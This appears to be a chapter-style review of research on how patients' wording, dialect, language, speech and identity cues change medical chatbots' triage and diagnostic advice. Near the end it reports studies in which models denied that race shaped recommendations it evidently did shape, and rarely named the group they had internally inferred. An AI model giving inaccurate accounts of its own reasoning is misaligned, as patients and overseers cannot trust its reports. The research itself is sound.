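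### Typos, tone and gender in requests for advice

These exam questions ask for the best answer among a few options, usually a diagnosis. Patients more often want to know whether they need medical care, and wording can change that advice too. In 2025, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested this in *The Medium is the Message* by altering patients' messages in ways that should make no medical difference. Zewe's *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* lists the changes, which included typos, extra white space, missing gender markers, and uncertain, dramatic or informal language. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reported that models then recommended managing at home 7–9% more often. The changes altered advice more often for women than for men, and MIT News noted that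 models wrongly advised more women not to seek care, as judged by doctors.

A change in the model's advice is not always a mistake, however, because a doctor might also respond differently to a hesitant message. In MedPerturb, the MIT group therefore had 36 medical students and four models, including GPT-4, answer the same questions about 800 versions of cases. Changes in gender and style shifted the models' recommendations more than the students'.

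In September 2026, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Sense and Sensitivity* with ten physicians in place of students and a much larger set of 6,232 scenarios, of which the physicians judged only 2,454. The physicians and the models answered the same three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they need a test, referral or similar resource. The majority view of three physicians on the original case counted as correct.

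GPT-4o then rewrote the cases. In some versions it swapped the patient's gender or removed all signs of it, and in others it made the message more colourful or more uncertain. The changes of tone were slight. For instance, in a question about pain after sneezing, "my arms sometimes hurt" became "my arms really sometimes hurt".

Before any changes to the messages, GPT-4o answered correctly 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. The colourful tone reduced the models' accuracy more than the physicians'. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions, accuracy fell by about 10 points for GPT-4o, about 14 for Qwen2.5-32B (a Chinese open model) and 5 for the physicians.

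Some rewrites may have changed the case itself. To deal with this, the researchers repeated the analysis on only those cases where the majority of physicians gave the same advice before and after the change. Averaged over all the changes of tone and gender, the models lost the following amounts of accuracy:

| Model in *Sense and Sensitivity* | Change in accuracy where physicians' advice stayed the same, points |
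|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians' accuracy on these cases rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison somewhat favors them because the researchers selected cases in which the physicians' answers had been steady. Even so, the models' advice got worse on cases where most doctors saw no reason to change theirs. Gourabathina and colleagues add that an unchanged yes or no does not prove that two messages are medically equivalent. A doctor may want to see both patients but think one of them more urgent. MedGemma-27B was the steadiest model but also the least accurate to begin with.

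Two of the cases show that hesitant wording can lead models to recommend either more care or less. One patient had an upset stomach after a spicy lunch, and the physicians thought no test was necessary. When the wording was slightly more uncertain, all five models switched to recommending one. Another patient had found swallowing difficult and painful for a week and wondered whether the treatment was causing it. The physicians recommended a visit and tests. When the patient instead described "some difficulty" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect, four of the five models dropped both recommendations.

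The large studies' results also differ in direction. In the 2025 study, altered wording led to more advice to stay at home. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, the models tended to recommend more unnecessary care than physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. The two studies used different models and made different changes, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite results. For a patient, the safest conclusion is that wording can affect the advice, though not necessarily toward too little care.

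The results on gender need similar caution. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on whether a patient should come in fell from 92.7% to 79.1% when GPT-4o swapped the patient's gender, and to 76.8% when it removed the gender. Bias against women alone would not be expected to lower accuracy so much in both cases. The rewriting itself may have caused the drops, but the study did not test cases that GPT-4o had only paraphrased. When the researchers compared patients who were originally female with those who were originally male, most differences were not statistically significant. The exception was MedGemma-27B, which was consistently less accurate for women on whether they should come in.

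All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

### African American English

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models answered questions less accurately when the questions were in this dialect. A language model converted each question from Standard American English using 11 grammar rules. The questions covered 57 academic subjects, but the paper did not report results for medicine separately.

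All seven models did worse on the converted questions. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest, fell from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and mathematics, from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science, and from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities. It lost less than 2 points on logic puzzles. The models also gave less consistent answers when asked the same question in the dialect several times. A patient who asked twice might therefore be more likely to get two different answers.

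Prompts helped more here than in the experiment with exam cases. Combining several, including an instruction to take the role of an expert and one to recognise the dialect, narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy gap between standard and dialect questions from 10.7 points to 4.8. Accuracy rose by 7 points on the dialect questions and by about 1 on the standard ones.

The conversion itself may have caused some of the original gap. When the researchers converted the questions back into Standard American English, about 94% kept their meaning, so the rest may have become harder for reasons unrelated to dialect. Native speakers rated the converted sentences as fairly realistic, at 8 out of 10, but writing in the dialect is difficult for a model. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared models' attempts at the dialect with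 the speech and tweets of people who use it, and found that the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans. A test built on such text may partly measure how a model responds to stereotyped imitations of the dialect.

Using messages that people really wrote avoids this problem. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) uses both real messages and converted text to test a different component, the search that finds relevant medical documents before a model answers. Real messages have a different drawback, since people who write in different dialects may also ask about different problems.

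A result about dialect also may not hold for race. Many Black patients write to a chatbot in Standard American English, and a name or an explicit statement of race may affect a model differently than dialect does. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes this point in its title and includes dialect among its cues to race in questions about seeking care.

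### What the strongest models of 2026 do

Nearly all the results so far come from models that were small or old by late-2026 standards. Newer models have handled plain wording better, at least in easier conditions.

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in April 2026, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked whether a treatment works for a condition, using either technical or plain terms ("uterine carcinosarcoma" or "womb cancer"), and gave the models summaries of the same clinical trials each time. The models' conclusions were no less consistent when the questions used plain language. They suggest that a model depends less on the patient's vocabulary when it is given the evidence. In ordinary use, where the system has to find its own documents, a plain question might lead it to different ones.

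The patient's expectations did affect the answers. When Yun and colleagues asked the same positive question twice, such as "How effective is X for Y?", the two answers reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time. When one of the questions instead asked how ineffective the treatment was, agreement fell to 72.0%. Since even identical questions led to different conclusions about a quarter of the time, random variation accounts for most of the disagreement between differently worded ones. When a patient kept pressing the same view over four messages, the effect of framing roughly doubled, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%.

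The only test of the strongest models found that a patient's writing style had almost no effect on diagnosis. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, took 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital in November 2026 and rewrote each in six styles: neutral, very polite, poorly educated, anxious, dialectal and medically well informed. Every version contained the same key facts, in both Chinese and English. In Chinese, GPT-6.2 Astra diagnosed 97.9% of cases correctly in its worst style and 99.1% in its best. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 97.5% and 98.2%, and Gemini 4 Carbon between 96.7% and 97.8%. The English results varied just as little.

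Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the cases. Xia used common illnesses with typical symptoms and told the model which hospital department the patient was visiting, which is a strong hint. His rewrites were also short and stayed close to the facts, with nothing like the shopkeeper's two pages of worry or metaphor. It is less clear that better models explain the difference, because the small MedGemma 1.5 4B also varied little between styles, though it got only 54–58% of the Chinese cases right. An earlier 4-billion-parameter MedGemma had lost 13 points in the patient voices of Singh and colleagues. But Xia's small models gave such erratic answers that he left them out of his main analysis, so their results are inconclusive.

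Counting how many of the key medical terms appear in a model's answer is a common way to check whether it has understood a patient, but the count can miss meaning expressed in everyday words. In Xia's study, the poorly educated style seemed to lose nearly 7 points of information by this count because the models repeated the patient's own words, such as "a heavy pressure in the chest" for "retrosternal crushing pain". The meaning had survived. Xia's measure of whether the rest of the answer changed has a related weakness. It compares the words that two answers share, so it would hardly register a change from "see a doctor today" to "see a doctor this week". His results are therefore good evidence about diagnosis but much weaker evidence about how urgently the models told patients to seek care.

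There are no results for these strongest models on the retellings in *Same Illness, Different Voice* or the altered messages in *Sense and Sensitivity*. Xia also limits his conclusion to systems that receive a complete record at once. In a conversation, how a patient talks can change what the system asks next, and Xia cites a 2026 study by Omar and colleagues in which communication style changed a model's advice. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) simulates consultations to test such effects, using patients who have the same medical record but differ in education, emotional tone, fluency and occupation.

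The main experiments on voice kept the facts constant so that only the wording would vary. Linh's message, "chest pain, very tired", would fail that requirement because it omits the stairs. Xia's team would have rejected it and written a version that included them, but a chatbot that receives the message has to ask for the missing detail.

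## Other languages, speech and disability

Linh might have mentioned the stairs without being asked if she had been using Vietnamese. Some systems would let her write in Vietnamese or speak instead of typing, but each option introduces its own errors.

### Accuracy by language

Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, used GPT-4o-mini to translate 1,975 nutrition and health claims that British and EU regulators had authorised, then asked seven models in 21 languages whether the evidence supported each claim. On average, the models were right about 97% of the time in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is less like that of English.

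Every claim in this test was true, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The lower score in Persian means that the models wrongly rejected more true claims, but the test couldn't measure whether they also accepted more false ones. Garg and Fetzer also gave the same models 9,088 English claims, some true and some false, that journalists had checked. Error rates ranged from 28% to 44%, so the models did worse on these messier English claims than on the tidy Persian ones.

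Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best newer ones lose much less outside English. For *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), physicians and other medical experts corrected translations of 1,000 medical questions into eight languages. On the questions with fixed answers, 14 models averaged 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. They averaged 15 points lower in Swahili and 29 points lower in Zulu.

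Most of that loss came from open models. The five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged at least 79% across Thai, Swahili and Zulu, within 6 points of their average in the other six languages. None of the open or specialised medical models scored above 60% on the same three. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers to protect privacy may therefore serve Zulu speakers much worse than a commercial chatbot would.

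Choosing the right answer is also easier than explaining it. When ten of the models wrote free answers, another model judged that 64% of the Zulu answers had problems with medical terms and that 31% were in the wrong language or mixed languages. These figures are rough, because the researchers compared the judging model with human experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, and agreement was poor in Japanese.

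Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, found similar gaps in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu across nearly all of the 56 models they tested. To narrow the gaps, they trained small models further on medical text in 12 languages. Average performance rose by nearly 40%, and in the best case it more than tripled, for a language with little digital text. Small models start from a low base, so larger ones might gain less. Neither this study nor *HealMed* included Vietnamese.

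### Answering directly or translating through English

A developer can have the model read and answer Linh's messages in Vietnamese, or can use a translation program to turn her messages into English and the model's English replies into Vietnamese. Translating makes sense if the model handles medical questions better in English, but meaning can get lost in each direction.

*PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested the first of those steps by giving 41 models questions from Iranian medical exams, both in Persian and in English translation. Translation helped the weaker models, raising accuracy from 39% to 50% for Meditron3-8B, a small medical model, and from 68% to 73% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3. GPT-4.1, the most accurate model, scored slightly lower in English (81%) than in Persian (83%). Translating the patient's message therefore helps less, and may do harm, when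 the model already handles the patient's language well.

Each model answered between 3% and 10% of the questions correctly in Persian but not in English. Some of these correct answers will have been luck, but others depended on where the patient lived. In one question, a 13-year-old with a dog bite needed protection from tetanus. Iranian children usually get their last routine dose at six, and the Iranian protocol calls for antibodies and a booster if more than five years have passed since the last dose. The model chose both when it read the question in Persian. In English it chose the booster alone, as Western guidelines often recommend. The translation kept the medical facts, but the use of Persian had been the only sign that the patient was in Iran.

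Translating the reply back into the patient's language can cause similar problems. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 health consultations, and the criteria for grading a chatbot's answers, for use in Japan. They had to replace foreign emergency numbers with 119, American blood pressure stages with Japanese ones, and one blood thinner with another, all of which a perfect translation would have left unchanged. A language model with web search drafted the changes, and specialist physicians rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch, so adapting material to a country need not take much more work than translating it.

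Researchers often test a translation from English by translating it back and comparing the two English texts. A translation that leaves difficult medical terms in English will match the original very well, although the patient may not understand it. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026), which covers eight languages, includes a check for this problem.

Translation can also spoil a model's training, as Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues (2026) found in *HerHealthEval*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to decide whether a woman's health question was routine or a reason to see a doctor. A script had labelled the training examples by searching the answers for English words about consulting a doctor. It missed the equivalent words in the French and Arabic translations, so it labelled most of those examples routine. The trained model then misclassified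 99.4% of the French and Arabic cases that needed a doctor as routine.

When the researchers copied each label from the English original instead, the figure fell to 57% in French and 56% in Arabic. Both are still very high, though the untrained model made the same mistake in 72% of English cases. A similar script also set the test's correct answers, and no clinician checked them, so the comparison between the two trained models is more reliable than any of the percentages.

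### The same headache in six languages

A model can rate the same symptoms as equally serious in two languages and still give different advice. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash 30 times in each of six languages. The patient was 38 and had two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. The model's average severity rating was close to 8 out of 10 in every language, but its advice varied. Wong then added a sentence saying the patient was in the United States.

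| Language of the message | Sent to emergency room, no location given | Sent to emergency room, US location given |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Wong thinks the model guesses the country from the language and follows that country's customs, such as seeing a clinic doctor first in Japan. Two further tests support this explanation. The model recommended the emergency room only 7% of the time for an English message that placed the patient in Tokyo, and 37% of the time for the Japanese message after it was translated into English. The explanation fits Arabic less well, because Arabic speakers already got the same advice as English speakers.

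Wong recommends stating the patient's location, and in this case doing so protected immigrants from advice that wasn't urgent enough. But with every patient in the United States, the rates varied more than before, from 40% to 97%, and the model now sent English speakers to hospital least often. The study covers one model and one case, and no doctor judged which advice was right. It is still worth asking patients where they are, and Linh's system needs to know anyway to find her a ride.

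### What patients leave unsaid

All these tests assume that the patient has put the facts into words. For *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 patient navigators, who help Spanish-speaking patients in the United States with appointments, paperwork and translation. One navigator, a native Spanish speaker from Mexico, was trying to explain seizures to a Guatemalan student who called his condition "falling asleep". Another noticed that words for the stomach, chest, shoulder and neck vary a little between regions.

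The navigators generally thought that patients still understood the main points, and that such differences mostly made them less comfortable. The risk may be greater with a chatbot, which would ask different questions about chest pain than about stomach pain. Some Guatemalan patients speak a Mayan language such as Q'anjob'al but ask for Spanish because Spanish interpreters are easier to get. They might well choose Spanish from a chatbot's language menu too.

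Patients also withhold facts when they fear being judged. Parents who share a bed with their baby often tell the doctor they use a crib, because they know that is the expected answer, so they never hear how to make sharing a bed safer. Other patients nod through an appointment out of respect for the doctor's authority and leave without understanding what they were told. One navigator deals with this by reminding patients, in front of the doctor, of questions they mentioned to her earlier. If a chatbot only asks "Do you understand?", these patients will probably say yes out of politeness even when they don't.

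Some patients might tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person. One navigator expected a chatbot to spare people the embarrassment of describing a condition to someone else. But the navigators were reacting to drawings of imagined systems, and Huang and colleagues did not interview patients.

### How a misheard word becomes a clinical error

Speech helps people who find typing hard. Usually, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and a language model works from that text alone. If the recogniser makes a mistake, the language model can't check the recording.

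Developers usually measure speech recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of words the program got wrong, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" transcribed as "there isn't some extra bleeding". One of the five words is wrong, so the error rate is 20%. Hearing "some" as "sum" would give the same rate but do no harm.

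Ellis and colleagues had two clinicians compare 298 things patients said with the automatic transcripts. Some came from real calls in which an AI agent checked on patients after cataract surgery, and the rest from mock consultations. Word error rate was a poor guide to which mistakes the clinicians considered serious. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at judging seriousness, matching the clinicians' agreed rating in 90% of 50 test cases. However, it had the correct transcript to compare with, so this method can help a developer choose a speech recogniser but can't catch a mistake during a call.

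The best speech recognisers now get about 4.4% of words wrong across a standard set of recordings, and 5–12% wrong in spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). Accents can raise these rates considerably. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared error rates for standard American or southern British English with those for the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English.

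Over the four years, the gap shrank reliably on only two of the eight sets. On one of those two, even the system that did best with Vietnamese speakers had an error rate 10 points higher for them than for Americans. Picking the worst accent in each set makes the gaps look large, and developers built some of these systems to cover many languages rather than to be the most accurate in English. But if Linh tries to speak English, her accent is one of those the systems handled worst.

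Short answers, which are common in consultations, are even harder to recognise. In *CARB* (2026), recognisers had word error rates of 34–68% on single-word responses. Giving them the context of the conversation helped, but also made them more likely to write the expected answer when the speaker had said something else. A recogniser could therefore record a common symptom when the patient had reported an unusual one.

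### Whether speech errors change triage

In *TriageSim*, Srirag, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how much speech recognition errors affect a model's judgement of urgency. Language models played nurse and patient in 814 emergency department conversations. A speech program then read the conversations aloud in Australian, Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern accents, with telephones and sirens in the background. The speech recogniser Whisper made errors on 5.7% of the nurses' words and 16% of the patients', whose speech included more hesitations. For patients, the error rate was highest with Middle Eastern accents (19.4%) and lowest with Chinese accents (13.2%). In one conversation, Whisper transcribed "fall" as "four".

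The researchers then had other models assign each case an urgency level, and scored their agreement with the correct level from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On the Australasian triage scale, three text models averaged 0.33 from the clean text and 0.31 from Whisper's transcripts, while a fourth model that worked from the raw audio scored 0.28. On an American scale, scores were about 0.26 for all three kinds of input.

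Srirag and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness was clinical reasoning rather than transcription. That is fair for these models, but their agreement was already so low that transcription errors could hardly reduce it further. Such errors could lower it more for a model that triaged well from clean text. The synthetic voices were also clearer than those of real patients in a busy department. Most importantly for fairness, the study breaks down speech errors by accent but not triage results, so a small average loss could hide a large one for some patients.

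A system could guard against these errors by reading back the few facts that would change its advice ("You are bleeding more than before, is that right?") and letting the patient correct them. Neither *TriageSim* nor Ellis and colleagues tested this.

### Disability, reading and devices

Speech recognisers also do worse with older adults and with people whose speech is affected by Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome or dysarthria (weak or poorly controlled speech muscles). *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study in which error rates were 15–34% for older adults with normal cognition and 23–34% for a group with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia. The ranges overlap a good deal, so a recogniser may make many errors even with an older patient whose memory is sound.

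Cognitive impairment can also affect what a patient remembers and how well they stay on topic. *TriageSim* gave its simulated patients different levels of recall and a tendency to drift off topic. It did not report whether these traits made triage less accurate, and it did not test ways of adapting to them. A system could ask one question at a time and invite a carer to confirm which medicines the patient takes, though the patient may find it harder to speak freely with a carer present.

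A deaf patient can avoid speech recognition by typing. Typing helps less if the patient's first language is a sign language, because written English is then a second language, as it is for Linh. A blind patient can speak, or use a screen reader that reads the replies aloud, but will have trouble if the system answers with an unlabelled picture or asks for a photograph of a rash. These adaptations follow from how the tools work, but neither *TriageSim* nor the multilingual exams measured how well a medical chatbot serves deaf or blind patients.

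Simpler wording does not help a patient who cannot read. Huang's navigators send voice messages or use pictures for people who can read neither English nor Spanish. One navigator made a flyer with pictures and a QR code that played the information aloud in Q'anjob'al, but many families did not know how to use the code. A recording that plays in a messaging app they already use might have worked better.

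Other patients have old phones that run apps badly, or live in trailers where they must step outside for a signal. Many worry about who will see their information, especially if they or their relatives lack legal immigration status. Navigators thought most patients would tell a chatbot their symptoms but hesitate to log in or let it save the conversation. On a shared phone, a saved conversation could reveal an illness to the rest of the family.

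Huang and colleagues suggest small models that run on the phone itself, which need no connection and send no data away, together with a quick way to delete conversations. They did not test this, and they expect such models to reason less well. In *HealMed*, even open models much larger than a phone can run did badly in Swahili and Zulu, so patients who speak less common languages might have to choose between a private answer and an accurate one.

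### When a person should take over

None of these studies tested a rule for handing a conversation to a person, but their results suggest when a handover would help. A system should bring in an interpreter if it can't establish a fact that would change its advice, such as where the pain is or whether the patient is bleeding. An interpreter should be there from the start in languages where the developer's tests show that the system performs much worse.

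In an emergency, however, waiting for an interpreter could do more harm than a misunderstanding would. If Linh's message might describe a heart attack, the system should tell her in Vietnamese to call an ambulance, and then look for an interpreter.

Patients sometimes need a clinician even when the language is clear, for instance when deciding whether to stop a medicine or hearing a frightening diagnosis. One navigator, who has a long-term illness, remembered a nurse who sat with her through bad news and kept asking whether she understood and whether she wanted to stop. Nearly all the navigators worried that AI would replace this kind of company.

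Interpreters can fail too. At one navigator's clinic, they must translate word for word and are not allowed to step in when they notice a misunderstanding between doctor and patient. Phone interpreters often use words that Q'anjob'al speakers do not know. When a system hands a conversation over to an interpreter or clinician, it should pass on its translation along with the patient's original words, or the recording if the patient agrees, so that they can find where any misunderstanding began.

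## Learning about the patient by asking, inferring and remembering

When Linh tells a system "chest pain, very tired," it can try to learn more in several ways. It can ask her whether the pain comes on when she climbs stairs. It can guess from her language or name what people like her usually need. If she has used it before, it can also look up what it saved about her or what her medical record contains.

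| Source of knowledge | Reliability | Burden on the patient | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Good if she understands the question and feels safe answering | Time, effort and some privacy | She gives up, or gives the answer she thinks is expected |
| Inferring | Poor for any one person, even where groups differ on average | None that she notices | A stereotype shapes the reply without her knowledge |
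| Remembering | Good at first, then worse as her life changes | Little, until she has to find and fix a mistake | Old, wrong or private facts resurface |

### Capable models and incomplete messages

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people get medical help from a chatbot when they have to decide what to tell it. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical problems, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose the right level of care and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

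When the models received the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5% and 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition more often than the chatbot users did and chose the right level of care about as often.

The transcripts suggest that accuracy was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, probably because they lacked some of the facts they needed. Participants then often left the right condition out of their final answers. The models had suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people could not tell which to keep. Better explanations might help people choose, but they can't make up for facts the model never received.

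Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. All the participants had the full description in front of them, so they had not forgotten their symptoms. Most of them probably did not know which ones mattered. Real patients also have to notice and remember their symptoms, though they have a stronger reason to keep trying.

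The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a high exam score does not guarantee that they will. On some topics, models answered more than 80% of exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right.

### Chatbots that ask first

An obvious remedy is a chatbot that asks for missing details. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at Google over four studies with 163 people in the United States, who brought their own health questions. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions over several turns to one that answered immediately, and all ten answered the questions it asked.

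In the second study, only one person in ten replied to the chatbot's questions. The chatbot now wrote longer answers and put its questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Participants overlooked the questions or did not think they needed to reply, and one called them "rhetorical questions". The researchers then tried moving the answer to a side panel, so that only the questions appeared in the main conversation.

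In the final study, 130 people used both this design and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The ordinary model asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, compared with 4% for the context-seeking chatbot. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the context-seeking chatbot and 3.3 with the ordinary model. Participants found the context-seeking chatbot more helpful and better tailored to their situation. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would choose next time.

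Sayres and colleagues measured people's opinions, so we don't know whether the advice was more accurate. The sample was also skewed towards people who find such tools easy to use: 61% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 73% felt extremely confident using phone apps.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because clinicians also judged the conversations. In the Google Health app, 802 US adults prepared for a doctor's appointment using either a plain chatbot or one that followed a set sequence of steps. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The structured chatbot began by asking about the visit, the symptoms and relevant history, but only as far as its later steps required. Clinicians unaware of the study design judged that 98.9% of its completed conversations fitted the patient's health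 context, compared with 90.4% for the plain chatbot. Among people who answered a survey, 74% of those who used the structured chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% of those who used the plain one.

The questions did not seem to drive people away, since about 42% of conversations stopped early with each chatbot. But the structured chatbot also explained what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the questions it asked patients. The study also excluded people with known mental health disorders, sexually transmitted infections or pregnancy, who may be the most likely to find a chatbot's questions intrusive.

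Developers can measure the burden of asking by counting questions and minutes, as *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* did for 116,890 sessions with a public symptom checker. That study included only completed sessions, so it leaves out anyone who quit because they found the questions too burdensome.

### Choosing the next question

Since every question costs the patient something, a system should ask the most useful ones first. A standard way to choose is expected information gain, the amount by which an answer should reduce the system's uncertainty on average. The system gives each possible illness a probability p and measures its uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is 0 when one illness is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. For a yes-or-no question q, the gain is:

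IG(q) = H(now) − [P(yes) × H(after yes) + P(no) × H(after no)]

*Project Hermes* (2026) uses follow-up questions to check health predictions from wearable devices. It applies this rule at each step, asking the question with the largest gain and updating the probabilities with the answer before choosing the next question.

Suppose Linh's message makes a heart problem and a strained muscle equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose 80% of patients with the heart problem, but only 20% of those with the strained muscle, would say that climbing stairs brings on the pain. Whichever answer Linh gives, one explanation rises to 80% and the other falls to 20%, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Asking about stairs thus removes 0.28 bits. Asking whether she had slept badly would remove less than 0.01 bits if 60% of heart patients and 50% of those with a strained muscle would say yes.

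This rule looks only one question ahead. In *Project Hermes*'s tests on synthetic data, it gained 94% as much information as planning three questions ahead, and took one or two seconds instead of more than 30. But gaining information quickly does not guarantee a better diagnosis. In *ProbMedTOD* (2026), choosing questions by information gain alone gave worse results in six of eight comparisons than having a language model choose them using both the probabilities and the conversation so far.

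The rule also ignores how serious each illness is. Settling which of two harmless conditions a patient has may provide more bits of information than ruling out an unlikely heart attack, but ruling out the heart attack is far more important. A medical system should therefore ask about danger signs first, even when another question scores higher.

*Grounded in Reality* (2025) avoids calculating probabilities by training a model on what experts asked next in past conversations. This approach assumes that the experts asked for the most useful information. The model could therefore learn any unequal questioning in those conversations, as AMIE could from its transcripts.

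Simply telling a model to ask questions can make its diagnoses less accurate, as happened in MediQ, a 2024 experiment cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026). A system also has to decide when to stop asking and either answer or hand the case to a clinician.

### Asking about money, work and transport

The system has to ask about practical matters such as Linh's transport as well as her symptoms, but questions about money or family can feel like prying. A sensible test for each question is whether any likely answer would change the reply. By that test, the system should ask whether Linh can reach a hospital tonight, but not what she earns or why she has no car.

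It helps to ask about obstacles instead of the person. For example, the system could ask, "Would anything make it hard to get there tonight, such as transport, cost, work or looking after someone?" Linh can then mention the bus without explaining her finances. The system can tell her why it is asking and still give her the medical advice if she skips the question. In an emergency, it should give the advice before asking about obstacles.

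The system should ask Carol the same question. If it asked only patients who seemed poor, it would offend some of them and miss people like Carol, who has a car but might be looking after a grandchild tonight.

The system can ask about preferences more easily once it has ruled out unsafe options. For example, if a video call and a visit are both medically suitable, it can ask which the patient prefers. A separate question is whether a circumstance such as not having a car should change the urgency of the advice.

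These suggestions are reasonable but untested. Sayres and Tan surveyed people about topics such as helpfulness, confidence and satisfaction, but did not ask whether any question had felt intrusive.

### Guessing who the patient is

A model may also guess facts that nobody has told it. An inferred identity is a group membership that a system guesses from cues such as a name, dialect or topic. A stated identity is one that the patient or the record gives explicitly.

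Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, tested how a user's stated or implied race affects recommendations of universities and neighbourhoods in the United States. They sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models, including GPT-4o. Some requests stated the user's race, some used a dialect or mentioned something associated with a racial group, and some gave no clue. The researchers then looked up the share of people in each recommended place who belonged to the user's race. Stating a race changed this share most, mentioning something associated with a group changed it less but consistently, and dialect had little effect.

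The researchers also asked the models whether race had influenced their recommendations. The neighbourhoods GPT-4o recommended to users who had given no clue to their race averaged 12% Black residents. For Black users, the average was 36% when the model answered yes and 16% when it answered no. At least some of the "no" answers were therefore wrong, although the shift was much smaller in those cases.

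Kantharuban and colleagues say that the models "obfuscate" the role of race. That word suggests concealment, but the models may be unable to identify what shaped their earlier answers and generate plausible replies instead. Either way, a patient can't rely on asking the chatbot whether her identity affected its advice.

Users who gave no clues to their identity got roughly the same recommendations as White users, so leaving out those clues did not make the recommendations neutral. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found a different default in models that process speech directly. On health questions, they chose content meant for women 83% of the time when the speaker was a woman, but content meant for men only 32% of the time when the speaker was a man. They similarly favoured women's content when they had no voice input. A system that makes no guess about a patient may still give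 advice that suits some patients better than others.

Asking a model directly what it has guessed about a user doesn't work well either. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested three small open models on 14,000 conversations in which a scripted user asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and personality traits. The study used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a user's group from the numbers inside the model. After six rounds on topics stereotypically associated with Asian people, the probe identified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. Yet when the user asked, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

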